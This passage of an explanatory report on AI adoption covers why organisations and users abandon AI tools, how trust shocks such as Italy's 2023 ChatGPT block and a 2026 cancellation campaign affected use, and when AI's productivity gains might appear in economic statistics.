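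NANDA's researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They warned that their success rates were only a rough guide. If the 5% success rate is based on the 52 organisations, only two or three of them succeeded. Workers did not appear to be giving up on AI, as the report also found that employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, although only 40% of the companies had bought official subscriptions.

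### Systems that organisations withdraw

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations stop building or using AI systems. They searched the 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems from 2016 to 2025. Organisations had deployed 85% of these before abandoning them. They also surveyed people who work on AI systems, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned.

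| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from the people affected, staff or others | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 | 14 |
| Changing priorities or other problems within the organisation | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

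Most cases had several reasons. The two columns differ greatly because the database records systems that caused a public controversy, while the survey also included projects that ended before anyone outside the organisation had heard of them. Neither column shows how often organisations withdraw AI systems, because the survey sample is tiny and the database leaves out systems that nobody complained about.

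*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Nari Johnson and colleagues, studied 40 systems that organisations gave up because of actual or potential harm. The campaigns against these systems went through six stages: discovery of the harm, diagnosis of its cause, dissemination of the findings, dialogue with the organisation, decision and "death". Campaigners could go back to an earlier stage, for example by gathering more evidence after an organisation refused to act.

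These campaigns are mostly about systems that organisations use on other people, such as software for screening job applicants or predicting crime. The campaigns are a poor guide to whether office workers will stop using chatbots, because workers can usually drop a chatbot without campaigning against it.

Withdrawal often isn't final. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases from their count because the system had come back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued testing in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept selling the rest. Several people in the survey said their organisations might return to an abandoned project when they had more time or staff. In three cases, the organisation had decided it would be cheaper or easier to have someone else do the work. One of these organisations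 had been building its own language model. An organisation that drops its own model to buy OpenAI's has ended a project but still uses AI.

### Firms that start and stop

A count of firms that have stopped using AI altogether would be the best measure of abandonment by employers. The Census Bureau's headline figures give only the share of firms using AI at the time of each survey, so they combine the firms that started with the firms that stopped. Suppose a town has 1,000 firms, and the number using AI rises from 180 in December to 230 in October, which is roughly what happened nationally. Very different histories fit those two numbers:

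| Firms using AI in December | Firms that stop | Firms that start | Firms using AI in October | Share of December's users lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 50 | 230 | 0% |
| 180 | 20 | 70 | 230 | 11% |
| 180 | 90 | 140 | 230 | 50% |

In the last row, half of December's users gave up AI while the town's adoption figures looked healthy. As in the treadmill town, the adoption line can hide how many people quit, even when it is rising rather than flat.

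The loss in the middle row is close to that in Gallup's panel, where 12% of users stopped between surveys. A firm stops using AI only when all of its users do, so firms should quit less often than workers. But most American firms have only a few employees, and a firm with one AI user stops when that person does.

The Census Bureau surveys the same firms every twelve weeks, so researchers could use its data to estimate how many stop using AI. The survey asks only about the previous two weeks, however, so they would have to allow for firms that use AI occasionally. Suppose 100 firms each use AI in about half of all two-week periods, more or less at random. About 50 would say yes in any survey. In the next one, about 25 of those would say no and about 25 of the others would say yes, so half of the users would seem to have quit although no firm had changed its habits. Researchers should therefore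 count a firm as having given up AI only after it answers no several times in a row.

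## Can a loss of trust reverse adoption?

People usually stop using an AI tool one at a time, because it disappointed them or they found a better one. A trust shock is a sudden event that lowers confidence in a technology or its maker, such as a leak of private messages or a fatal mistake. It could make many people quit in the same week, deter people who were about to start, or lead a government to ban the technology.

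### What a scare does to the plateau

Suppose the treadmill town has reached its plateau. Of its 400 potential users, 320 use a treadmill, and a tenth of those 320 quit each year. A treadmill then badly injures a child. The level at which use settles depends on how the accident changes people's behaviour.

| Effect of the accident | Households using a treadmill in the long run |
|---|---|
| 80 households quit at once but might start again | 320 |
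| 80 households quit at once and never start again | 256 |
| A fifth of users quit every year from then on | 240 |
| Owners influence other households half as much from then on | 240 |

In the first row, the long-run plateau, 1 − d/q, stays the same because one bad week changes neither the quitting rate, d, nor the influence of existing users, q. Use falls to 240 households, recovers to about 262 after a year and 278 after two, and takes between four and five years to get within 5% of its old level. A forecaster who saw 240 households using treadmills couldn't tell from that number alone whether use had dipped temporarily or reached a new plateau.

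In the second row, the pool of potential users shrinks to 320, and use settles at 80% of that. A short scare can therefore cause a lasting drop in use, but only if the people who quit stay away.

If the accident happened while treadmills were still spreading, it might only delay growth. A town that lost 40 of its 160 users would get back to 160 in about 15 months and then keep growing. A ban can push use close to zero whatever people think of the product, but use can recover after the ban if people still want it.

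### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known experiments on how people lose trust in a machine are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how business students would rank in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

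Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, another saw the model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. They earned $1 for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the right answer.

Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. They also had less confidence in it, at about 2.5 on a five-point scale compared with 3.0 in the group that saw no results. Seeing their own forecasts miss, usually by more than the model's, did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

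Seeing the model's results also made people less likely to choose it when 1,446 people predicted how American states ranked for airline passengers, although their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. The same happened when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw the results of both the model and the human forecaster saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. In the smaller airline study, the effect among people who had seen the model do better could have been chance, but it was clear when Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the study with more people.

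Participants who had seen no results had more confidence in the model than in themselves, so these people did not distrust algorithms from the start. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore similarly found in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In a 2021 experiment by Benedikt Berger and colleagues, people who had seen both an algorithm and a human adviser make errors relied less on the algorithm, but the difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved. AI models have improved a lot since 2022, which should help their makers win back people who notice.

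The experiments probably exaggerate how readily people would quit a chatbot. Participants had to use the model for all ten forecasts or for none, while someone who gets a bad answer from ChatGPT can ignore it and still use the next one. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly, and chatbot users can edit any answer they get.

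People also have to notice an error before it can put them off. Samia Kabir and colleagues checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found that 52% were wrong, but people who read the wrong answers missed the errors 39% of the time. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) reports that many still preferred ChatGPT because its answers were thorough. Kabir's study tested a much weaker ChatGPT than today's. But if better models make fewer errors and those errors are harder to spot, people will have fewer reasons to quit, whether or not they should trust the answers.

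### Quitting after a bad start

Someone who gives up on ChatGPT after one useless answer can't find out that the answer was just bad luck or that the product has improved. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this a belief trap in *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*.

In one model, a person chooses between ChatGPT and a search engine every time they look something up, based on how useful they expect each to be. Each use of ChatGPT moves their estimate of its usefulness part of the way towards what they just experienced. Suppose someone rates a search engine at 1.0 and expects ChatGPT to be worth 1.2, although its true value to them is 2.0. Their first answer is so bad that they rate it −1.0. If they move their estimate halfway, it drops to 0.1. They go back to the search engine and rarely use ChatGPT, so their estimate may stay near 0.1 for years.

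Ma and colleagues fitted the model to the browsing records of 1,344 Americans who used ChatGPT in its first six months. They then simulated two hypothetical users 10,000 times each: a "fast learner", and a "slow learner" whose experiences with ChatGPT were a less reliable guide to its value. They counted a user as trapped if, after a year, their chance of choosing ChatGPT was below 1% of what it would be if they knew its true value. The slow learner was much more likely to be trapped, even when ChatGPT was equally useful to both.

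The trap exists in the simulation, but nobody has yet observed it in the records. To see how people's beliefs changed, Ma and colleagues needed at least two uses from each person, so they left out the 42 of 1,386 ChatGPT users (3%) who had tried it only once. The 3% figure probably understates how many people quit after a bad first session, because opening a second chat that evening counted as another use. Still, it gives no sign that many people left after a single poor answer.

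The simulated slow learner escaped the trap after using ChatGPT 200 to 400 times in training. Reading news about AI at the sample's typical rate would have taken two to four years to have the same effect, and a better product would have had to be roughly four to eleven times as useful. That suggests a company can't easily win back disappointed users by improving its product. But people have more ways out of the trap than the simulation allows. It doesn't let them learn from colleagues, who made a large difference to whether Microsoft's engineers tried a new tool, and it leaves out the AI answers that people now see in search results without asking for them.

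### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The service returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky compared software developers' activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy with activity in Austria, France and Spain. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered about 8,000 users and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. The 2024 version, which replaces it, covered more than 36,000 users and found no significant change in overall output, though Italian developers were less likely to close issues (reported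 bugs and other tasks).

Less experienced developers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they found hard to check. The result for these developers is less secure than the finding of no overall change, because most of the increases in their output are no longer statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing many outcomes. The increase in the share of their proposed changes that projects accepted remains significant.

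Italians soon looked for ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and faded over the next three. Use of Tor bridges, which hide an internet connection and are harder to block, averaged roughly 9% higher over the week. The gain among less experienced developers also shrank after the first two days. One explanation Kreitmeir and Raschky offer is that these developers still preferred ChatGPT because learning to code without it was harder. If so, they returned to a tool that made them less productive, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion.

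So the block probably interrupted use without making people want ChatGPT less. But the evidence covers only four working days and measures code rather than chatbot use, so it can't show whether some Italians stayed away in May. The authority's complaint was about privacy, a concern many users may not have shared.

### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

The 2026 campaign against ChatGPT is a better test of users' own reactions. It began in early February as QuitGPT and grew much larger after a dispute over military uses of AI. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for all lawful purposes without assurances that the department would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or to control fully autonomous weapons. On the evening of Friday 27 February, OpenAI announced that it would take Anthropic's place, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New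 Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026).

The reaction online was immediate. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that a Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, and that some campaigners also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political group. QuitGPT's organisers claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions, but Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) notes that nobody has verified the figure. Even if they all cancelled, they would be less than 0.1% of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, though they would account for a larger share of its revenue.

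The most widely quoted figure comes from Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, written for the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before, or almost four times as often. Few people delete an app on any given day, so the share of users who deleted it may still have been small. If one user in a thousand normally does, then about four in a thousand did that Saturday.

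ChatGPT's daily users in the United States also fell by 13% that Saturday, but most of that drop was probably due to the weekend, when fewer people are at work or school. Compared with the previous week, daily users were down by only 2%.

The effect on uninstalls lasted for weeks. Uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, at about 200% above the app's average, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). If the illustrative daily uninstall rate of one in a thousand had tripled for a whole month, about 6% of users would have left who otherwise would have stayed, assuming none came back.

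Futurism reports that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. These figures overstate the campaign's effect because ChatGPT had also gained users. OpenAI reported about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. If the uninstalls are worldwide, the rate per user was nearly three times as high as a year earlier in March, but only about 30% higher in April. Most of the increase had therefore disappeared within two months.

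Many of the people who left seem to have moved to Claude. It had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and ChatGPT then regained its lead by a much smaller margin than before. Sensor Tower puts Claude's share of the American market at nearly 14% in May, up from 4.4% a year earlier. The number of Americans paying for Claude grew by about 75% between January and mid-May, and the growth continued after a spike in March, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), which relies on card payments by 28 million people. The card data in the section on cancellations show a tripling by April, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

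The campaign didn't cause all of that growth. Anthropic had released a better model in February, and people often switch when a rival releases a better product. Claude's American downloads also jumped by 37% on the Friday, although most of the day had passed before OpenAI announced its agreement. So some of Claude's new users probably came more because of Anthropic's refusal than out of anger with OpenAI.

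ChatGPT kept growing. It reached a billion monthly users in May, and its number of weekly users grew about as much in the five months after the Pentagon agreement as in the five months before.

Total use of AI also grew. The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming recorded a rise among working-age Americans that spring. Worldwide, people were on course to spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). The campaign lowered trust in one company, and people who wanted to leave could install a similar product within minutes. They would have no such substitute if a scandal made them distrust every AI company, but no scandal that large has happened yet.

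Three months later, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models over a disputed security flaw, three days after one of them launched. The Next Web suggests that the clash helped Claude win customers, but its card data can't show this because they end in mid-May, before the June shutdown.

### Nuclear power before and after the accidents

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that lost the public's trust, but government figures show that American utilities' orders for new reactors had collapsed years before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades after the accident.

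| Year | Reactors ordered in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 |
| 1975 | 4 |
| 1976 | 3 |
| 1977 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 |
| 1979 | 0 |

Reactor orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The main reasons were economic. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year but grew less than half as fast after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer new power stations. Reactors had also become much more expensive to build, and high interest rates added to the expense because utilities had to borrow for years before a new reactor produced any electricity to sell.

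Three Mile Island still did some damage. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded expensive changes to reactors under construction, which probably contributed to some cancellations. But utilities finished many of the other reactors, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11% in 1979 to around 20% in the early 1990s. Orders for new reactors suggested decline, so either measure alone would have been misleading.

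Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was a far worse accident. Its reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. By then, the number of new reactors started worldwide each year was already well below its mid-1970s peak. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. Neighboring France kept its reactors and built more. Global nuclear electricity output kept rising for about two decades after the accident.

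The clearest reversal came later, in Japan. Nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, none in 2014, and less than a tenth in 2024. New safety rules, court cases and local opposition kept many reactors closed long after the emergency, so the accident acted like a lasting rise in the quitting rate. Three Mile Island alone is therefore weak evidence that trust doesn't matter.

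In Italy and Japan, a few institutions could shut down nuclear power for everyone. AI has hundreds of millions of users who each decide for themselves, so distrust would reduce use only if many of them acted on it, or if governments or large employers did. AI use could also fall much faster than nuclear power did in most countries, because people can stop using a chatbot the day they lose trust in it, while a reactor runs for decades after its owner stops ordering new ones.

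### Why people use what they distrust

Americans have become more concerned about AI while using it more. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while only one in ten were more excited than concerned. In Slovenia, trust in AI services fell during a year in which use of them jumped.

Joachim Baumann and colleagues measured a similar shift in Switzerland. They surveyed about 1,500 people before OpenAI released ChatGPT and about 1,500 afterwards. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to make decisions rose from 18% to 26%. But they asked about AI's role in various kinds of decision, and someone could object to a computer deciding on a loan and still use ChatGPT to write letters.

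Gallup found that the share of Generation Z in the United States who said AI made them angry rose from 22% in 2025 to 31% in 2026, while the share using it barely changed. Only 19% of the group never used AI in 2026, so even if all of them were angry, another 12% of the group were angry and used it anyway. That is about one in seven users, and the true share is probably much higher.

One reason for this gap is that opinion polls measure what people think AI does to society, while people decide whether to use it by what it does for them. A student may believe that AI will destroy entry-level jobs and still use it for an essay, because writing without it would take longer and wouldn't save anyone's job. Some people also use AI because their employer or school expects them to. And people who use a tool every day learn more about its faults, so use can itself cause distrust.

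The gap could close in several ways. If a failure harmed users themselves, for example by publishing their private conversations, they would benefit personally from quitting. Stigma could have a similar effect. People who are embarrassed to use AI may stop recommending it, which would reduce existing users' influence on others and lower the level at which adoption plateaus.

People can also act on their opinions without changing their habits. An Italian in 1987 could vote against nuclear power without giving up electricity, and an American who uses ChatGPT every day can vote for a politician who promises to restrict it. The effect of voters' distrust on AI use would then depend on what the new law covered. A ban on AI in hiring would not affect most private use, while strict limits on new data centres could make computing scarcer and raise the price of AI for everyone.

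## When would the economic effects arrive?

A technology can spread for years before it shows up in economic statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that you could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of input. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, while total factor productivity (TFP) also takes into account capital such as equipment and buildings.

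Forecasting AI use is therefore not enough to forecast its economic effects. Firms may need years to turn use into extra output, and a cut in investment could hurt the economy before use falls.

### Electric motors in steam factories

In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David explained Solow's puzzle by comparing computers with electricity. According to History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but a careful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient.

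A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one big engine through shafts and belts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked well enough. Before the 1920s, owners who bought electric motors usually used them to turn sections of the old shafts, so the factory kept its layout. The larger gains came when firms built new plants in which each machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

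Electricity supplied just over 50% of the power used in American factories in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before the 1920s, then by more than 5% a year during the 1920s. Measured productivity growth therefore surged only after electricity supplied about half of factory power.

David and Wright think the 1920s surge in US manufacturing productivity came from electrification and changes in the labor market together. The First World War and the immigration laws that followed ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages relative to prices were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often.

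An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot for drafting letters is a bit like a factory owner attaching an electric motor to an old drive shaft. Letting AI settle the simple claims and reorganising the department around the difficult ones would be closer to building a new factory. That reorganisation should be much quicker than replacing a factory, since nobody has to wait for a building to wear out. The history of electrification is a good reason to expect a delay, but it is a poor guide to how long the delay will be for AI.

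### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm takes work that produces nothing to sell. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that official figures therefore understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later.

Suppose the insurer's 100 employees produce $10 million of services a year. One year, five of them stop their usual work to redesign how the company handles claims. Output drops to $9.5 million, so measured productivity falls by 5%. But the five employees have also produced a better way of working, worth about $500,000, which national accounts mostly leave out. The next year all 100 are back at their usual work and output is $10.6 million, so measured productivity rises by almost 12%.

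The true gain is about 5%. If the redesign counts as output, the firm produced $10 million in both of the earlier years. In the third year, the firm also uses the redesign as an input, as it would use a new building. If that input is worth $100,000 a year, productivity has risen by a factor of 10.6 ÷ 10.1, or about 1.05. Over time, the error in measured productivity follows a J shape, dipping and then rising. It disappears in the long run, once firms are investing at a steady rate.

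Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate these hidden assets from share prices. When investors value a firm at much more than its measured assets, they treat part of the difference as training, know-how and reorganised work. After adjusting for the hidden assets tied to computer hardware and software, they put American TFP at 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017, up from 11.3% at the end of 2004. The effect of AI was small but growing. However, share prices also reflect investors' hopes, and during a boom this method could easily count some of that hope as an asset.

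A J-curve near its bottom is also hard to tell apart from a disappointing technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that productivity may instead be growing slowly because the technology is less useful than people expect.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Factories that used more AI were less productive at first, with one standard deviation more AI use associated with about 1.3% lower total factor productivity. Their growth then picked up. Among younger factories, the same difference in AI use was associated with roughly 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021.

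The study found that much of the early loss was real rather than a measurement error. Factories using AI held more unfinished goods and shed workers. At older factories, about half of the loss in TFP came from giving up management practices that had worked well. The later gains may be overstated because they cover only the firms that survived the dip. The study is about industrial systems that make predictions and recommendations, and its first survey predates ChatGPT by five years.

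The delay may be shorter for generative AI. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, linked Ramp's spending records to workforce data for more than 21,000 American firms. The firms that spent most heavily on AI had 10% more staff two years after they started, but only began adding staff after six to twelve months. Firms that spent little saw no significant change. Firms that adopt AI tend to be growing faster already, and extra staff don't necessarily mean more output per person, so the study is better evidence of the length of the delay than of the size of the gain.

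### Adding up the tasks

Economists usually estimate the eventual size of the gain with a short sum:

Long-run gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced this version in his 2024 paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He estimates a gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years, and argues that even this could be too high because the early evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn.

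Arnon does the same calculation in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a September 2025 paper for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The resulting projection is several times larger.

| | Acemoglu | Arnon |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labour income in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 40% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 23%, rising later |
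| Saving on each of those tasks | About 14% of total cost (implied by the result) | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% |
| Gain in TFP | At most 0.66% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055, 3.7% by 2075 |

Acemoglu and Arnon differ in the first row because they interpret the same study differently. The study sorted tasks by how much of each one AI could do. Acemoglu leaves out tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work, while Arnon counts each of them as 70% exposed. If Arnon also counted tasks where AI could do less than half of the work, at a quarter of their value, the exposed share would be 48% and the gain by 2075 would be 4.4%.

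The 23% is a weaker input than it looks because it comes from a study of computer vision, which is software that interprets images. In that 2024 study, Maja Svanberg and colleagues examined when it would pay a firm to build such a system for a particular job. A firm can often use a language model for a new job without building anything, so a larger share of exposed tasks may be worth automating.

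Much of Arnon's projected gain also comes from assuming that AI will improve. If labour makes up about 60% of the cost of the affected tasks, the starting inputs give a gain of 40% × 23% × 25% × 60%, or about 1.4%. Arnon expects AI to affect 15% of the economy within two decades and its savings to reach 40% eventually. With the same labour share, those inputs give 3.6%, close to the projection for 2075.

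Arnon gets a timetable by multiplying the long-run gain by an adoption rate. The rate is an average of how quickly four earlier technologies spread in the workplace, counting from each one's first mass-market product: the personal computer (1981), the internet (1995), cloud computing (2006) and the smartphone (2007). Each technology was used by 40% to 50% of workers by the end of its first decade, and growth in use then slowed sharply.

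The adoption curve affects only when the gain arrives. Arnon defines the adoption rate as a share of the tasks that firms could profitably automate, so it always rises towards 100%, just as adoption in the Bass model always rises towards its ceiling. Anyone who thinks AI use will stop at a lower level would have to change the 23%. On this timetable, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.2 at the peak in 2032. After that, the boost fades to less than 0.04 points a year.

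Generative AI reached 40% of American workers in about three years, much faster than the technologies on which the curve is based. But a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user and has automated very little, so faster adoption doesn't mean that Arnon's timetable is three times too slow. The multiplication also assumes that gains rise in proportion to adoption. In American factories, most of the gains came after adoption passed the halfway point, and if AI follows the same pattern, the timetable would be too fast.

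### A delay and a lower ceiling

Suppose that full adoption of AI would raise a country's output by 10%, and that adoption follows a logistic curve with its midpoint in 2031 and a rate of 0.5 a year. The gain in year t is then

10% ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 2031)))

The table compares this path with one where the adoption ceiling is half as high and one where adoption follows the same course three years later.

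| | Gain in 2031 | Gain in 2035 | Gain in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 5.0% | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| Ceiling half as high | 2.5% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Three-year delay | 1.8% | 6.2% | 10.0% |

The delay looks worse than the lower ceiling in 2031 and remains so until late 2032. By 2045 the delay no longer affects annual output, whereas the lower ceiling permanently reduces it by 5%. The cumulative loss from the delay equals 30% of one year's output. The cumulative loss from the lower ceiling passes that total around the end of 2036 and keeps growing.

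Most possible setbacks to AI adoption belong in one row or the other. A J-curve dip, a shortage of computing power or a temporary scare would act as a delay. Lasting refusal or a permanently higher quitting rate would lower the ceiling.

Growth rates can also be misleading, because AI can stop adding to growth while keeping output higher. On the original path, AI adds 1.25 percentage points to growth in 2031 and almost nothing in 2045, when output is still 10% higher than it would have been without AI. If people then gave up AI, most of that 10% would be lost.

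### What firms and official figures show so far

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run with central banks, of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had made no difference to their firm's labour productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had made no difference to employment.

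The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or 2.25% among American firms. The 1.4% figure is more than twice Acemoglu's upper limit for a whole decade, and almost as much as Arnon projects by 2035. They also expect AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so about half of the expected productivity gain comes from higher output and half from lower employment.

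Executives know their own firms well, which makes this better evidence than a guess about the whole economy. But nine in ten have seen no effect from AI so far, which isn't encouraging. Yotzov and colleagues also measure productivity as sales per employee, and a firm can raise its sales by taking customers from a competitor, which adds nothing to the national total.

It isn't surprising that so few firms have noticed an effect. American workers spent 5.3% of their hours using generative AI in August 2026, according to the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. If each of those hours saved 15 minutes, workers would save about 1.3% of their working time. Few firms could detect a change that small in their sales per employee, which vary by more than that in an ordinary year. Workers may also spend some of the saved time on longer breaks or more carefully worded emails.

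Official productivity figures are strong, but they can't settle the question either. Output per hour in American business outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter, though by only 0.3% in manufacturing. Those quarterly figures are first estimates, which the Bureau usually revises.

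In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), economists interviewed just before the release attributed the trend to strong output and weak hiring, which kept total hours worked from growing much. They did not mention AI. It could be one reason for the weak hiring, but the economists also cited slow growth in the labour force.

If Arnon is right, AI accounts for less than 0.1 percentage points of the 2.1%. Quarterly growth rates vary by far more than that, so nobody could find the effect in the national figures. An extra percentage point of growth a year would be easier to see, but telling it apart from chance variation would take several years.

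### The value that GDP misses

One benefit does arrive as soon as people use AI, but gross domestic product (GDP) leaves most of it out. GDP measures what people buy, and most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues tried to measure that gain in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have needed $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives the $172 billion a year cited in the section on caps, up from $116 billion. By comparison, consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on the leading companies' AI tools in 2025.

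The typical user values AI much less than the average suggests, since half would have given it up for about $11. Roughly $60 of the $124.50 average comes from the 12% who turned down even $500, whom the method counts as valuing AI at exactly $500. Some of them may value it at thousands of dollars a month, but others may have disliked the question. Also, nobody in the survey actually had to give up AI.

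Adding the whole $172 billion to a productivity forecast would count part of the gain twice, because nearly half of the users also used AI for work, and some of that value should eventually reach GDP. The growth between the two surveys is still hard to dismiss, since any bias in the method was probably about the same in both. Because this value depends directly on use, it would disappear the month people stopped using AI, long before productivity figures could show the loss.

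### Does diffusion set the pace?

All of these forecasts assume that the economic effects of AI depend on how fast it spreads. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people, organisations and laws change slowly, however quickly models improve. They expect the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

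The evidence so far mostly supports them. Workers took up chatbots very quickly, but they use them for a small part of the working week and still seem to supervise most of what AI does. Most firms report no effect.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published a very different forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the authors think that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

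If they are right, how thoroughly a few laboratories use AI for their own research matters far more at first than the share of Americans who use it. A laboratory can change how it works without waiting for hospitals or insurers. Better AI would then produce better AI, and the rest of the economy would be adopting a product that kept improving.

The task-based sum can't represent this. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for setting aside AI's effect on research, and suggests that even a mild change, such as research coming to rely more on computing, could double the rate of productivity growth. Arnon also notes that the projection leaves out effects on innovation, new products and new kinds of work. So a small result from the sum is not evidence that AI won't speed up research.

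The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about how fast AI improves and the other about how fast people adopt it. Suppose automated research tripled the gain from full adoption in the worked example, from 10% to 30%, but did not speed up adoption. The gain in 2035 would then be 26.4%, up from 8.8%. If adoption also came three years late, the gain would still be 18.7%, more than double the original. Adoption would have to be delayed by almost six years to bring the 2035 gain back down to 8.8%. Slow adoption is therefore a good argument against a sudden transformation in the next year or two, but a weak one against a very large effect within a decade.

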